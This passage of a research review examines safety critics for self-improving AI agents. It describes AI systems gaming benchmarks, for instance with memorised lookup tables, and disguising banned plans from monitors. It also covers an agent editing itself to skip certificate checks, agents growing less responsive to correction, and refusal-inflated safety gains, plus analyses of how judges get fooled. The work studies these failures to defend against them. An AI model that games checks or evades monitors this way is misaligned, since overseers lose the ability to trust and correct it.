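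Requiring human approval for changes to the constitution allows mistakes to be corrected without basing the changes on benchmark scores. Pu and colleagues hold that changes to behavioural requirements need authorisation and an evaluation of their effects on safety and on the people affected. The agent can still suggest changes. For example, if a rule bans all network access and the critic keeps vetoing a useful tool that looks up software documentation, the agent could ask for an exception. A person might let the tool read a single documentation site but not send anything out. The loop should then also test the archived variants against the new text, because otherwise the next parent may be one that passed under the old rules.

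*Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* proposes a similar procedure for Anthropic's document, which it describes as a perpetual work in progress. Anthropic would commit to asking both Amanda Askell, who leads its work on Claude's character, and the latest Claude Opus about every change, and to announcing when it overrode either. The model could object to a change but not block it. That seems about right for an improvement loop too, because an agent may be the first to notice that a rule makes no sense but also has the most to gain from a looser one.

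Allowing amendments with human approval looks like the better policy, as long as reviewers properly examine each change. Reviewers who see only the benchmark gain from a proposed exception will be under much the same pressure to accept it as the self-improvement loop. They also need to see which previously rejected variants the new wording would allow. A few bans can be exempt from amendment, much as Ouroboros protects only some of its principles from deletion.

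### When the agent can edit its own improvement machinery

This policy assumes a clear boundary between the agent and the process that improves it. *Hyperagents* (2026), from researchers at Meta and several universities, moves that boundary. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people designed the step that decides what an agent should improve, and the agents couldn't alter it. A hyperagent combines a *task agent*, which does the work, with a *meta agent*, which modifies the task agent. Both are part of one editable program, so the meta agent can rewrite itself too.

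Other parts of the loop stayed fixed. According to The Decoder's *Meta's hyperagents improve at tasks and improve at improving*, the system couldn't change the set of tasks or the outer loop. *Predict Before You Modify* (2026), a later project that builds on hyperagents, keeps their evaluation procedures and their fixed rule for selecting parents.

Designers have good reason to make the meta agent editable. With an editable meta agent, performance on a test of predicting whether a conference would accept a paper rose from 0.0 to 0.710, compared with 0.630 for an established baseline. With a fixed meta agent, there was little or no improvement. Designers have less reason to make the selection rule editable. In early trials where the system could edit that rule, the rules it produced beat random selection but not hand-designed rules. On that evidence, designers lose little by preventing the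 agent from editing the selection rule and any critic attached to it.

Even if the meta agent cannot alter the critic, its changes to the rest of the system make the constitution harder to write. Specific rules refer to parts of the system, such as a log, a marker or an approval step. Once the meta agent has reorganised those parts, a rule may refer to something that no longer exists, and a variant can comply without being any safer. Frequent amendments would keep the rules current, but reviewers would then have to understand components that no person designed. A broad principle such as "do not undermine oversight" stays applicable for longer, but the critic must work out what counts as oversight in the new design.

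Checks on earlier versions are also less useful, because the part that produces later versions may have a flaw. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno in which a hyperagent trained on tasks involving websites with self-signed security certificates, which browsers normally distrust. The meta agent added a standing instruction for the task agent to skip the certificate check. Later versions inherited this instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks outside their training, even after further evolution on a clean benchmark. A specific rule against disabling certificate checks would have easily caught the instruction, but someone would have had to anticipate the problem to write that rule.

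### Passing the tests without keeping the principles

*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* raises a deeper objection to relying on a constitution. A constitution sets out what the principles say, but the agent may change how it learns and what it pays attention to. It could then pass familiar tests but fail to apply the principles to new cases. It could also stop responding to correction, so that amending the constitution would have no effect on it.

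This can happen without malice. If an agent learns from both task rewards and human corrections, and corrections sometimes lower its score, it might edit its learning rule to give them slightly less weight, and later do so again. The agent would still receive every correction and look competent, but each correction would change its behaviour less. An agent might also learn a correction as an isolated exception. For example, it might be told not to send a user's insurance number to a friend, and send the passport number instead.

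The paper's experiment is only a small illustration, with neither a constitution nor a self-modifying agent. It compares a simple classifier that stopped training at a set limit with one that continued. Their accuracy was almost identical, at 0.917 and 0.915, but the classifier that continued gained about 12% less from the same corrective training. The gains were 0.0050 and 0.0044, with standard deviations of more than 0.003, so the difference is much smaller than the variation between runs.

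The best reply is that a critic only has to recognise violations, whether or not the agent has absorbed the principles. People can amend the critic's constitution even if the agent no longer responds to correction. The archive also helps, because the loop can return to an earlier variant that still responded. The danger is smaller for agents whose model weights stay frozen. Such an agent may acquire a harness that ignores new instructions, but engineers can remove the harness and recover a model that responds to them as well as before.

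That reply is weaker for agents that retrain their own weights, and for any violation that the critic fails to recognise. In those cases, the paper's proposal to test responsiveness to correction directly is sensible. Before admitting a variant, the loop would give a copy of it a new principle and a fixed number of examples, then check its behaviour in situations that the examples didn't cover. The agent that stopped sending insurance numbers would pass only if it also withheld the passport number. The loop would reject any variant that fell below a minimum level of responsiveness, however well it obeyed the existing constitution.

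The paper doesn't try this test on a self-improving agent. A loop that used the same corrections every time would soon select for variants that handled those corrections well, so the test principles would have to change each generation. The agent would also have to be prevented from editing those principles or the gate.

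## How much do critics reduce cheating and unsafe behaviour?

Few of the critics that researchers have tested in self-improvement loops work from a constitution. Most check for something narrower, such as signs of cheating, breaches of a handful of rules, or harm according to a learned measure. When they find a fault, some only warn the agent, others change its reward or training data, and a few can block a change to the agent.

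### Advice that doesn't affect selection

In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) tested a critic that could only warn. Their agents improved programs without changing their own harness, so the experiment tests an improvement loop and its critic, but not lasting changes to the agent.

The researchers gave the loop a proxy score and kept a more realistic test hidden. On KernelBench, the agent rewrote 43 *kernels*, small programs that run on a graphics processor. The proxy score measured how fast each kernel ran on its own, and the hidden test measured whether the kernel sped up a full training run for a model. On ALE-Bench, the agent wrote programs for ten problems such as packing and scheduling. The proxy score used a limited set of cases, and the hidden test used the full set.

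They ran the loop for 100 steps on each task, using Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5. They counted an optimisation as reward hacking if the proxy score rose without a true gain. This happened in 73.8% of the KernelBench optimisations and 46.8% of the ALE-Bench ones.

Much of this may not be cheating in the everyday sense, because a kernel can really be faster on its own and still make no difference to a training run that spends most of its time on other operations. But the researchers also warn of blatant exploits, such as switching off the gradients a model needs to learn, or writing code that works only for a narrow set of input sizes.

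Longer searches made the problem worse. After 10 steps, the share of KernelBench tasks with a proxy gain was 26.4 percentage points higher than the share with a true gain. After 100 steps, the difference was 57.8 points. (The abstract describes these figures as the percentage of reward hacking, which seems inconsistent with the figure of 73.8% for runs of the same length.) The researchers think the early steps find most of the real improvements, and later steps increasingly find ways to raise the proxy score without real improvement.

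*SpecBench*, a later benchmark from the same team, includes a clear case of this. One search for a C compiler produced a real one that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search then selected a program that looked up memorised answers in a 2,900-line table. That program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

The Weco AI researchers added a self-critique step called *retrospection* to reduce hacking. The model reads the history of the search, including the code changes and scores, and judges whether the search is exploiting the benchmark. If it flags exploitation, its warning goes into the prompts for later steps. The researchers compared four review schedules against having no reviews.

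| When the model reviewed the search | Hacking rate, KernelBench | Hacking rate, ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| At random, 10% chance per step | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| At random, 15% chance per step | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| At random, 20% chance per step | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

On KernelBench, two of the four schedules cut hacking by 17 and 19 points, and the other two did not usefully reduce it. On ALE-Bench, the best schedule cut hacking by about 4 points, while reviewing each new best score raised it by about 21.

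One likely reason for the weak results is that the loop kept choosing candidates by proxy score, regardless of the model's critique. In the compiler search, the lookup table would have stayed at the top of the ranking even after a warning, and the next step could have built on it.

The results may differ between the benchmarks because some kinds of cheating are easier to spot in code. A line that switches off gradients looks wrong to anyone who knows the field. On ALE-Bench, hacking means fitting the visible cases too closely, and the code for that may look like ordinary tuning, so a reviewer without the hidden cases would have trouble telling them apart. False alarms could also hurt results, because a warning about a legitimate improvement may steer the search away from it, and a review after every new best score gives the most opportunities for this. The researchers didn't test either explanation.

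It is also odd that a 15% chance of review helped on KernelBench when 10% and 20% didn't. The reported uncertainty in each model's rate without reviews was at most about 4 points there, so luck isn't a convincing explanation, but the pattern has no obvious mechanism either. On ALE-Bench, with only ten problems, the uncertainty reached 19 points for one model. Anyone who copies the successful schedule will probably have to tune it again.

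Improving the proxy also gave mixed results. When SpecBench added visible tests that combined several features, the gap between visible and hidden scores fell from 35 points to 9 on a database task but grew by 25 points on the compiler task.

Hacking can also fall without a critic, as it did in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*. A decline during a run is therefore weak evidence that a critic worked, unless a matching run without the critic shows no such decline.

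### Lowering the reward

A penalty gives the critic's opinion some influence over training. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (Liu, Fu and Ho, 2026) compares a penalty with anchoring, a method the paper introduces, and with no safety measure at all. It uses three small models and two training methods, Absolute Zero and EVOL-RL, both of which train a model on problems it creates itself.

With no safety measure, 500 steps of EVOL-RL training cut refusals of harmful requests from 99.0% to 69.9% for a Qwen model, from 98.7% to 75.4% for a Gemma model and from 96.2% to 72.1% for a Llama model. A penalty based on Beaver-Cost, an existing model that scores how harmful an answer is, slowed the loss of refusals but also reduced the gains in capability. Liu and colleagues show the penalty's results only on a graph, so there are no exact figures to compare.

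Anchoring works inside the model. Each layer of a language model passes on a long list of numbers that mean little individually. A *transcoder*, a separate network, re-expresses a layer's activity as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Liu and colleagues gave the models 1,429 harmful prompts and traced which features pushed them towards refusing. These features made up less than 2% of the total, and the researchers call them the safety circuit. During training, they subtracted an amount that grew as the circuit drifted from its original behaviour:

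training objective = task objective − λ × drift in the safety circuit.

The rest of the model could change freely. To check that these were the right features, the researchers switched them off in the Llama model, and refusals fell from 96.2% to 48.7%. Interfering with the same number of random features had no consistent effect.

With anchoring, refusal rates stayed above 95% in all three models, and capability rose about as much as without any safety measure. Exact refusal and capability figures are available for two other runs.

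| Run | Safety measure | Safety score | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, 500 steps | None | 69.85% | 64.72% |
| Gemma-2-9B, 500 steps | Anchoring | 98.47% | 64.58% |
| Gemma-2-2B, 5,000 steps | None | 61.24% | 45.82% |
| Gemma-2-2B, 5,000 steps | Anchoring | 95.81% | 45.37% |

These results for anchoring are impressive, but they don't show that penalties are a poor method, because the comparison was probably unfair. Liu and colleagues tried a range of weights for anchoring but report neither a weight nor any tuning for the penalty, and a badly chosen λ can make any penalty seem ineffective or harmful to performance.

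The comparison may have a more basic flaw, because the training problems were about mathematics and code, and the researchers don't say which answers Beaver-Cost scored. If it scored only solutions to those problems, almost none would have been harmful, and its scores would have been mostly noise. A fair test would mix harmful requests into the training and try several weights.

The anchoring results are also unclear. The paper gives the anchoring weight as 0.1 in one place and 0.8 in another. In the researchers' test on the Llama model, refusals reached only about 90% at a weight of 0.5, so 0.1 is unlikely to have kept them above 95%. For 0.8, they say only that the model refused fewer than 18% of harmless requests, which could still be a serious drawback. Anchoring also requires access to the model's internals and a model that already refuses properly. It preserves refusals, but nothing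 in the experiment suggests that it would stop an agent from gaming a benchmark.

Penalising cheating had a more encouraging result, though the available account is second-hand. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, describe a 2025 Anthropic paper by MacDiarmid and colleagues, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Models that learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning then misbehaved in unrelated tests. According to a summary by Failure First, MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried penalising any cheating that a classifier found during training. This prevented the cheating that the classifier could detect, and it prevented the wider misbehaviour if the researchers added the penalty partway through training.

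The summary gives no rates for the penalty, and it covers models in ordinary training, not self-improving agents. Still, it suggests that a critic that stops cheating may also prevent other harm. The summary lists another remedy, in which the researchers told the model that hacking was acceptable for the task. This cut the final misalignment by 75% to 90% but did not stop the hacking, so a loop that used only this remedy would still fill its archive with cheats.

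### Turning failures into lessons

Shao and colleagues' prompt repairs changed only what the agent read, but a critic's findings can also be used as training data to change the model itself. *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (Yin, Li and Wang, 2026) introduces FATE, a method that does this with an agent's own mistakes.

The agent attempts tasks with tools, and a verifier scores each attempt on security, usefulness, correct tool use and whether it avoids needless refusals. On most tasks, the verifier is a program that checks what happened, for example whether the agent sent an email that an attacker wanted it to send. When an attempt fails, the same model receives the task, its failed attempt and the verifier's feedback, and writes several corrected versions. The system then resets the environment, runs each correction and scores it.

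This second scoring is essential because many of the model's corrections are bad. Some are still unsafe, some just refuse, and some don't finish the task. FATE discards corrections that fall below a minimum on usefulness, needless refusals or tool use. It then keeps those on the Pareto front and ranks them by

r = Σ wₘzₘ − λ max wₘ(1 − zₘ),

where zₘ is the score on objective m and wₘ is its weight. The second term subtracts an amount for the worst weighted shortfall. As an invented example, let all four weights be 0.25 and λ be 1. A correction that scores 0.8 on everything gets 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75. One that scores 1 on three objectives and 0.3 on the fourth has a higher average, 0.825, but its r is only 0.825 − 0.175 = 0.65.

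There is no minimum for security, so a useful but unsafe correction can pass the first filter and stay on the front. Only the ranking penalises it. A designer who wanted a firm guarantee would add a security minimum.

The model then trains on the selected corrections, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning with r as the reward. Yin and colleagues ran the whole process twice. These are their results for Qwen3-8B on held-out tasks.

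| Measure | Before | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-injection attacks that succeeded | 81.2% | 54.0% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 13.2% | 39.2% |
| Harmless requests refused | 10.4% | 8.2% |
| Harmful requests carried out | 71.9% | 12.5% |

Safety improved here without any visible loss of useful work. The starting model was poor at both safety and useful work, so it had plenty of room to improve, and more than half of the attacks still succeeded afterwards. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, ended with 38.4% of attacks succeeding and 56.6% of tasks completed.

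Some of the reporting calls for caution, and an independent replication would be useful. The abstract presents a 33.5% cut in attack success and an 82.6% cut in harmful compliance as gains over strong competing methods, but both figures match Qwen3-8B's improvement over its own untrained version. Task completion under attack rose by 25.8 to 26.2 points in all five model families in the main comparison, which is remarkably uniform for models from five different developers.

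*SafeEvolve* (2026) describes a method that updates a model's weights and harness together. In one example, a user asks the agent to find private records and disclose them to an outsider. The harness retrieves stored guidance that the request itself is unsafe, so the agent refuses without using any tools and offers to help audit access controls. The verifier records no harmful compliance and gives a high safety reward, which is then used in training.

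On AgentDojo, the benchmark Yin and colleagues used for prompt injection, the method cut the attack success rate of a Qwen3.5-4B agent to about a third. Success on the benchmark's 97 ordinary tasks rose from 59.79% to 61.86%, a gain of two tasks, so the safe conclusion is that usefulness didn't fall. The researchers call the method only a bounded step towards recursive self-improvement, because people fix the schedule of searches and updates. They say that demonstrating true self-improvement would take tests over many generations.

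A different method, also called SafeEvolve, repairs the skills that an agent stores for later use. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) describes an agent that set up a monitoring service that sent out data about the machines it ran on, then saved what it had learned as a skill. Later, the agent got a routine request for a software build pipeline with some usage reporting. It retrieved a stored skill and wrote a pipeline that sent out the machine's environment variables, which often contain passwords.

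The repair method interrupted the spread of a harmful practice after the agent had learned it. With the method in place, the agent still wrote the files for the monitoring service, but the later pipeline sent nothing out. None of three new sessions retrieved an unsafe skill or did harm. The agent completed two of the three harmless tasks, so the repair may have made the agent less useful, though a single case isn't enough to tell by how much.

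### Stopping a change

The largest reduction measured in a self-updating loop comes from the gate in *DoppelVet* (2026). The gate addresses updates that look equally good to the loop's ordinary check but affect safety differently. In an invented example, an agent that has just handled a refund well could save the lesson "issue the refund" or the lesson "check the policy, then issue the refund". Both fit the evidence, since the customer got the money either way.

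DoppelVet constructs an alternative to each proposed update, runs both versions from the same state and compares what they do before the update can enter the agent's lasting memory or code. Over ten generations, the share of trajectories in which the agent degraded fell from 30.39% to 0.43%, and no degradation remained at the end. With nine different models as the verifier, comparison also caught more harmful updates than judging each update alone. A constitutional critic could use this method directly, by judging which of two versions complies better with a principle instead of whether one version complies.

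Anthropic has used a gate with written rules in its own research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 invent training methods to reduce ten kinds of fault in other models, such as deception and flattery. The agents shared results on a forum and built on each other's code for up to 48 hours. They weren't improving themselves, but the process had the usual parts of a self-improvement loop, including proposals, scores and a leaderboard.

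Before any training run, another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 read the agent's code. It approved a method only if the method didn't train on text from the agent itself or another frontier model, use benchmark data, or generate data with a larger model. A second monitor compared the code with a short paper the agent had to write in advance to describe its method. The approval applied only to that exact code, and the evaluator would not score anything without approval. This is close to a constitutional gate, although its principles concern honest research rather than harm in general.

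Chen and colleagues also put a gate on needless refusals. In a run that tried to make a 32-billion-parameter model safer on ten measures at once, the highest-scoring submission closed 48.0% of the gap between the starting model and a perfect score, but the gate rejected it because it refused far too many harmless requests. The best submission that passed closed 21.6%. Of the 73 submissions that the gates rejected in that run, 69 failed on needless refusals.

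Without this check, the search would have reported more than twice the safety gain, and much of that gain would have come from the model becoming less willing to help. The winner only just passed the gate. When a study reports a safety gain without a figure for harmless requests, part of the gain may come from the same unwillingness to help.

### Cheating that the monitors missed

After the main experiments, Chen and colleagues searched the records of all 1,601 methods, including the agents' written reasoning, for cheating. The records were too long for a model to read at once, so Claude Sonnet 5 read them in pieces and scored each piece for suspicion from 1 to 5. If any piece scored 4 or more, the whole record was flagged. Claude Opus 4.8 then read each flagged record in full. This process confirmed cheating in 39 cases, or 2.4% of the methods. An attempt to cheat counted even if it failed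 or the agent later abandoned it.

Most of these 39 cases were mild. In 26, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In 10, the agent built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in 8 it tried to disguise a banned plan from the reviewer. Some cases involved more than one of these. Only one case produced a top-three leaderboard score, through a lucky rerun of a method that already worked, and none produced a reported result.

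The 2.4% rate covers only detected cheating. If the monitors caught a fraction r of all cheats and never accused an honest agent, the true number of cheats would be 39 / r. SpecBench cites an earlier test in which GPT-5.2 detected 63% of reward hacks. That test used a different model and different tasks, so 63% is only a plausible value for r.

| Share of cheats that the monitors found | Estimated number of cheats | Share of 1,601 methods |
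|---|---|---|
| 100% | 39 | 2.4% |
| 63% | 62 | 3.9% |
| 25% | 156 | 9.7% |
| 10% | 390 | 24.4% |

The missed cases would probably differ from the detected ones. The quotations in the paper come from agents that wrote down what they were doing, and an agent that cheated without saying so would be harder to catch. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents weren't trying hard to evade detection and that a more reward-seeking agent could tamper with scoring or pick out favourable runs.

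The claim that no cheat won depends on the same monitors, but other evidence supports it. For each of the ten faults, the operating system kept one benchmark out of the agents' reach, and the top method beat the untrained model on all ten of these benchmarks. A method that only exploited the visible benchmarks would probably not have done that.

None of this shows how much cheating the gate prevented, because the ablation runs removed the forum, the literature review or internet access, but not the monitor. The agents also knew the rules and that a monitor enforced them, which may have deterred some cheating before they wrote any code to reject.

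Some of the results below come from comparing a loop with a critic to one without, while others come only from comparing a model before and after training.

| Study | What the critic saw | What it could do | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* | Search history, code changes and proxy scores | Add a warning to later prompts | KernelBench hacking went from 78.5% without reviews to between 59.1% and 81.6%; ALE-Bench hacking went from 44.1% to between 39.8% and 64.8% |
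| Liu and colleagues, penalty | The model's answers | Lower the training reward | Refusals fell less than with no penalty, but capability also rose less; no exact figures |
| Liu and colleagues, anchoring (not a critic) | Internal features linked to refusal | Penalise drift in those features | Gemma-2-9B scored 98.47% on safety, against 69.85% without anchoring, with almost equal capability |
| MacDiarmid and colleagues, as summarised by Failure First | Signs of reward hacking during training | Penalise detected hacks | Detected hacking stopped; no rates given |
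| Yin and colleagues | Actions, tool use and their results | Select corrected attempts for training | For Qwen3-8B, successful attacks fell from 81.2% to 54.0%, and tasks completed under attack rose from 13.2% to 39.2% |
| *SafeEvolve* | Harmful compliance and harm through tools | Reward safe behaviour in training | Successful attacks fell to about a third; ordinary tasks completed rose by two |
| *Practice Makes Unsafe* | Stored skills | Repair unsafe skills | In one case, no harm in three later sessions; two of three harmless tasks completed |
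| *DoppelVet* | A proposed update and an alternative, run from the same state | Stop the update before the agent keeps it | Trajectories with degradation fell from 30.39% to 0.43% |
| Chen and colleagues | Code and its description beforehand; full records afterwards | Block training and scoring; exclude cheats from results | Monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods; no run without the gate for comparison |

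## Does a critic stay accurate when the agent is optimised against it?

A critic that misses only 5% of cheating variants sounds dependable, but an improvement loop gives it many chances to fail. Suppose the loop produces 80 cheating variants, and the critic has a separate 5% chance of missing each one. The chance that it misses at least one is

1 − 0.95^80 ≈ 0.98.

On average, the critic misses four cheats. Even one miss can affect later agents, because a cheat that gets through usually has a high task score, so the loop is likely to build on it. The table gives the chance of at least one miss for other rates and numbers of attempts.

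| Share of cheats the critic misses | 8 cheats tried | 80 cheats tried | 800 cheats tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 8% | 55% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 8% | 55% |

To have less than a 5% risk of missing any of 80 cheats, a critic could miss no more than about one in 1,560 on average. Confirming a miss rate that low would take several thousand test cases.

Real errors are rarely independent. Suppose the 80 cheats use only ten tricks, with eight variants of each, and the critic gives the same verdict on every variant of a trick. The chance of at least one miss falls to 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. The average number of misses is still four, but when the critic fails, it lets through at least eight cheats. Asking the same critic again won't help, because it will make the same mistake.

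Two critics together catch fewer cheats when they share errors. If each critic misses 5% of cheats and their errors are independent, 0.25% of cheats get past both, and the chance that at least one of 80 cheats does so is about 18%. If half of the cheats that fool one critic also fool the other, 2.5% get past both, and the chance rises to about 87%.

A search that learns from rejections can raise the critic's miss rate. Suppose a critic at first misses 0.1% of cheats. Over 80 attempts, the chance of at least one miss would be about 8% if that rate stayed constant, but about 93% if it doubled after every ten attempts. The doubling is hypothetical, but loops do give a search ways to learn. Some pass the critic's objections to the model that writes the next variant, and that model may remove the fault or merely reword it. Even a yes-or-no verdict affects the search, because only the variants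 that pass can become parents.

How fast a real judge's error rate rises has to be measured by experiment. Much of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning experiments in which one language model is trained with another's verdicts as the reward. These experiments test the judge under optimisation pressure, but they don't include a constitution or a self-improving agent.

### Bias and noise in a judge's score

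Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, split a judge's score into three parts. For an answer y to a prompt x, scored by a written rubric R,

J(x, y, R) = r_true(x, y) + B(y) + ε.

Here r_true is the real quality of the answer, B is the combined effect of the judge's biases, such as higher scores for long or flattering answers, and ε is random noise. The paper defines reward hacking as training that raises the average of B while the average of r_true stays level or falls.

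Picking the variant with the highest score favours those the critic overrates, whether through noise or bias. If 80 equally good variants each get one score with normally distributed noise, the top score will on average be about 2.4 standard deviations too high. This is easy to correct by replacing the winner's score with a new one, whose noise didn't affect the selection. Rescoring doesn't remove a bias, though, and later variants can inherit whatever triggers it.

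With an ordinary judge, nobody can observe r_true and B separately, so Wang and colleagues added a known bias. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model scored each answer by the rubric. The same model, with different instructions, checked the answer for one chosen feature, and the reward went up by 0.5 whenever the model found it. They could then track the rubric score and the bonus separately.

The experiments trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO, in which a model writes several answers to each prompt and learns to favour those that score above the group's average. Each run used one planted preference, on either instruction-following tasks or health questions.

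| Planted preference | Step at which hacking began, instruction following | Step at which hacking began, health |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 116 | 91 |
| Phrases of blessing | none | 68 |
| Self-praise | 478 | 460 |
| A particular layout | 301 | none |

The researchers defined the start of hacking as the first step where the average bonus and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature both passed set thresholds. Hacking began in six of the eight runs, and in those six the total reward kept rising while the rubric score levelled off or fell. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model needed longer to find the features in the other two runs because they were so rare in those tasks.

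Within each set of tasks, hacking began earlier for features that were more strongly associated with successful answers. The researchers measured this association over the first 60 steps, before any hacking, as the odds of finding the feature in successful answers divided by the odds in unsuccessful ones. The odds of self-praise were only about half as high in successful answers, and the model exploited it last. Three runs per set is limited evidence, but the order held when the researchers changed the bonus to 0.3 or 1.0. This is probably because training reinforces a harmless habit along with the good answers it appears in, so the model already has the habit when the bonus starts to matter.

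A critic's most dangerous bias may therefore be one that favours a feature good variants also have. Tidy code is a plausible example, and a critic biased towards it might well have approved the edit that made the Darwin Gödel Machine's detector ineffective.

The preferred layout spread slowly even after the model had found it. When asked directly for that layout, Qwen3-4B produced it 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. The model's inability to produce the layout reliably was protecting the judge, and a more capable agent might not have that limitation.

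Hacking also damaged real performance. On a separate instruction-following test, the model scored 31.7 before training, 33.3 after training without a planted bias, and between 23.7 and 27.3 after training with one. On the health benchmark, training without a planted bias raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training that rewarded self-praise lowered it to 36.1. A second model judge won't necessarily detect the hacking. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark marked by a language model, the self-praising model from the instruction-following runs scored 10.5, while its counterpart without the bias scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suggest that the benchmark's judge may share the preferences the model had learned to satisfy.

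Wang and colleagues then built an agent to detect hacking from the training log. It could read the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compared early answers with late ones, proposed a shortcut that might explain the difference, measured how often that shortcut appeared, and narrowed down when its frequency rose sharply. The agent found the hacking in all six runs. In five of them, its estimate was within 16 steps of the reference date. In the sixth, which involved the layout preference, its estimate was 82 steps late but still within the range given by the researchers' different thresholds.

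Two simpler monitors, which examined each step in isolation, missed the hacking in all three health runs. A gate usually judges one variant at a time, so it may also miss a gradual change in style that would be obvious across a hundred variants. All six runs in this comparison contained hacking, so it can't show how often the detection agent would wrongly flag an honest run. The planted biases were also simple, single features, whereas a real judge has several that overlap.

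### Does a better judge hold out longer?

Gao, Schulman and Hilton described a version of this decline in 2022, which they called *reward-model overoptimisation*. Training against a learned reward first improved the true quality of a model's answers and then reduced it. According to *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026), the three researchers found that larger reward models suffered less from this. The size of the model being trained seemed to matter little, although they noted that other internal findings contradicted this.

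In Wang's own experiment, the initial improvement mostly did not appear. He trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, in 12 pairings with eight judges from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. Each judge saw the problem and the proposed solution, but no reference answer. The reward depended on how strongly the judge favoured "yes" over "no" when asked whether the final answer was correct.

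Before training, Wang measured each judge's AUC, which is the chance that it would score a random correct answer above a random wrong one. A judge that guessed would have an AUC of 0.5. He also set each judge's pass mark so that it accepted 80% of correct answers. The table shows what happened to five of the judges when the 0.5-billion-parameter model trained against them.

| Judge | AUC before training | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, steps 101–150 | Model's accuracy at step 150 (33% before) |
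|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.740 | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.844 | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.885 | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.842 | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo 2, 7B | 0.829 | 27% | 89% | 21% |

Even the strongest judge ended up accepting nearly half of the wrong answers. This measured result matches the rising miss rate in the invented example, so a test of the critic before the loop starts can badly understate how often it will fail later.

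Across the 12 pairings, average accuracy on unseen problems never rose by more than four percentage points. Wang also trained both models with a reward for correct answers. The larger model's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, but the smaller model's stayed near its starting level, so the judge isn't the only reason the smaller model failed to improve. The judge does seem responsible for the steep falls, since they didn't happen when the reward was for correctness.

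The wrong answers that the judges accepted were coherent. In one case, the 1.5-billion-parameter model worked correctly through a word problem until the last line, where it added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the answer. A critic reading a long code change could easily miss one wrong step in the same way.

Wang asked whether the judge's own ability or its lead over the model being trained mattered more. If the lead mattered more, a weak judge would be safe as long as the model was even weaker.

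The judge's ability predicted how badly training eventually fooled it better than its lead over the model being trained did. Across the 12 pairings, the correlation was −0.69 for ability (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14) and −0.30 for the lead, with an interval that included zero. Neither was clearly correlated with how quickly training fooled the judge, but two comparisons that Wang had specified in advance counted against the lead as a predictor. In one of them, the 3B Qwen judge had a bigger lead over the 0.5B model than the 7B judge had over the 1.5B model, yet training fooled the 3B judge about 3.5 times sooner.

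Wang concedes that 12 pairings can't formally separate the two explanations. They also hardly cover judges weaker than the model they judge, which is the situation people will face if agents become more capable than their overseers. The only judge smaller than its model solved the problems about as well as the model did. Wang cites a 2026 paper by Kenton and colleagues, which found that hacking got worse when the judge was weaker than the model in training. So a capable judge seems worth having on either explanation, but Wang's result doesn't support using a weak critic for a strong agent.

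Wang also took wrong answers that had fooled Qwen judges and gave them to a Llama judge that had not been used in the training. Answers that had fooled the smallest Qwen judge hardly fooled Llama. Answers that had fooled the larger ones also fooled Llama to some extent, though Wang notes that some answers counted as wrong in the largest judge's set were actually correct. This is mildly encouraging for panels, because a judge from another family can catch some errors that the first accepts. The Llama judge had an easier task than a regular panel member would, though, because rewarding only answers that pass both judges would select for errors that fool both.

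The models were small, each pairing had only two to four runs, and the judges answered without reasoning first. Claude Opus 5.5 ran all the computations and wrote the paper under Wang's direction, which is another reason to want an independent replication.

### Predicting which flaw the agent will find

A designer with limited time needs to know which of a judge's flaws to fix before training starts. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict this for 14 kinds of worthless answer that contain no real mathematics but that some judges are known to accept. Their judges, unlike Wang's, saw the correct answer and only had to compare it with the model's.

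Their prediction rests on a simple idea. Training can reinforce a trick only if the model sometimes tries it and the judge sometimes rewards it. For each kind of answer they calculated an *exposure*,

exposure = 256 × p × f,

where 256 is the number of answers in each training step, p is the share of the model's answers that are of that kind before training, and f is the share of problems on which the judge accepts it. As an invented example, a trick that fools the judge 90% of the time but makes up 1% of the model's answers has an exposure of about 2.3. A trick that fools it only half the time but makes up 4% of the answers has an exposure of about 5.1, so the model should exploit that one first.

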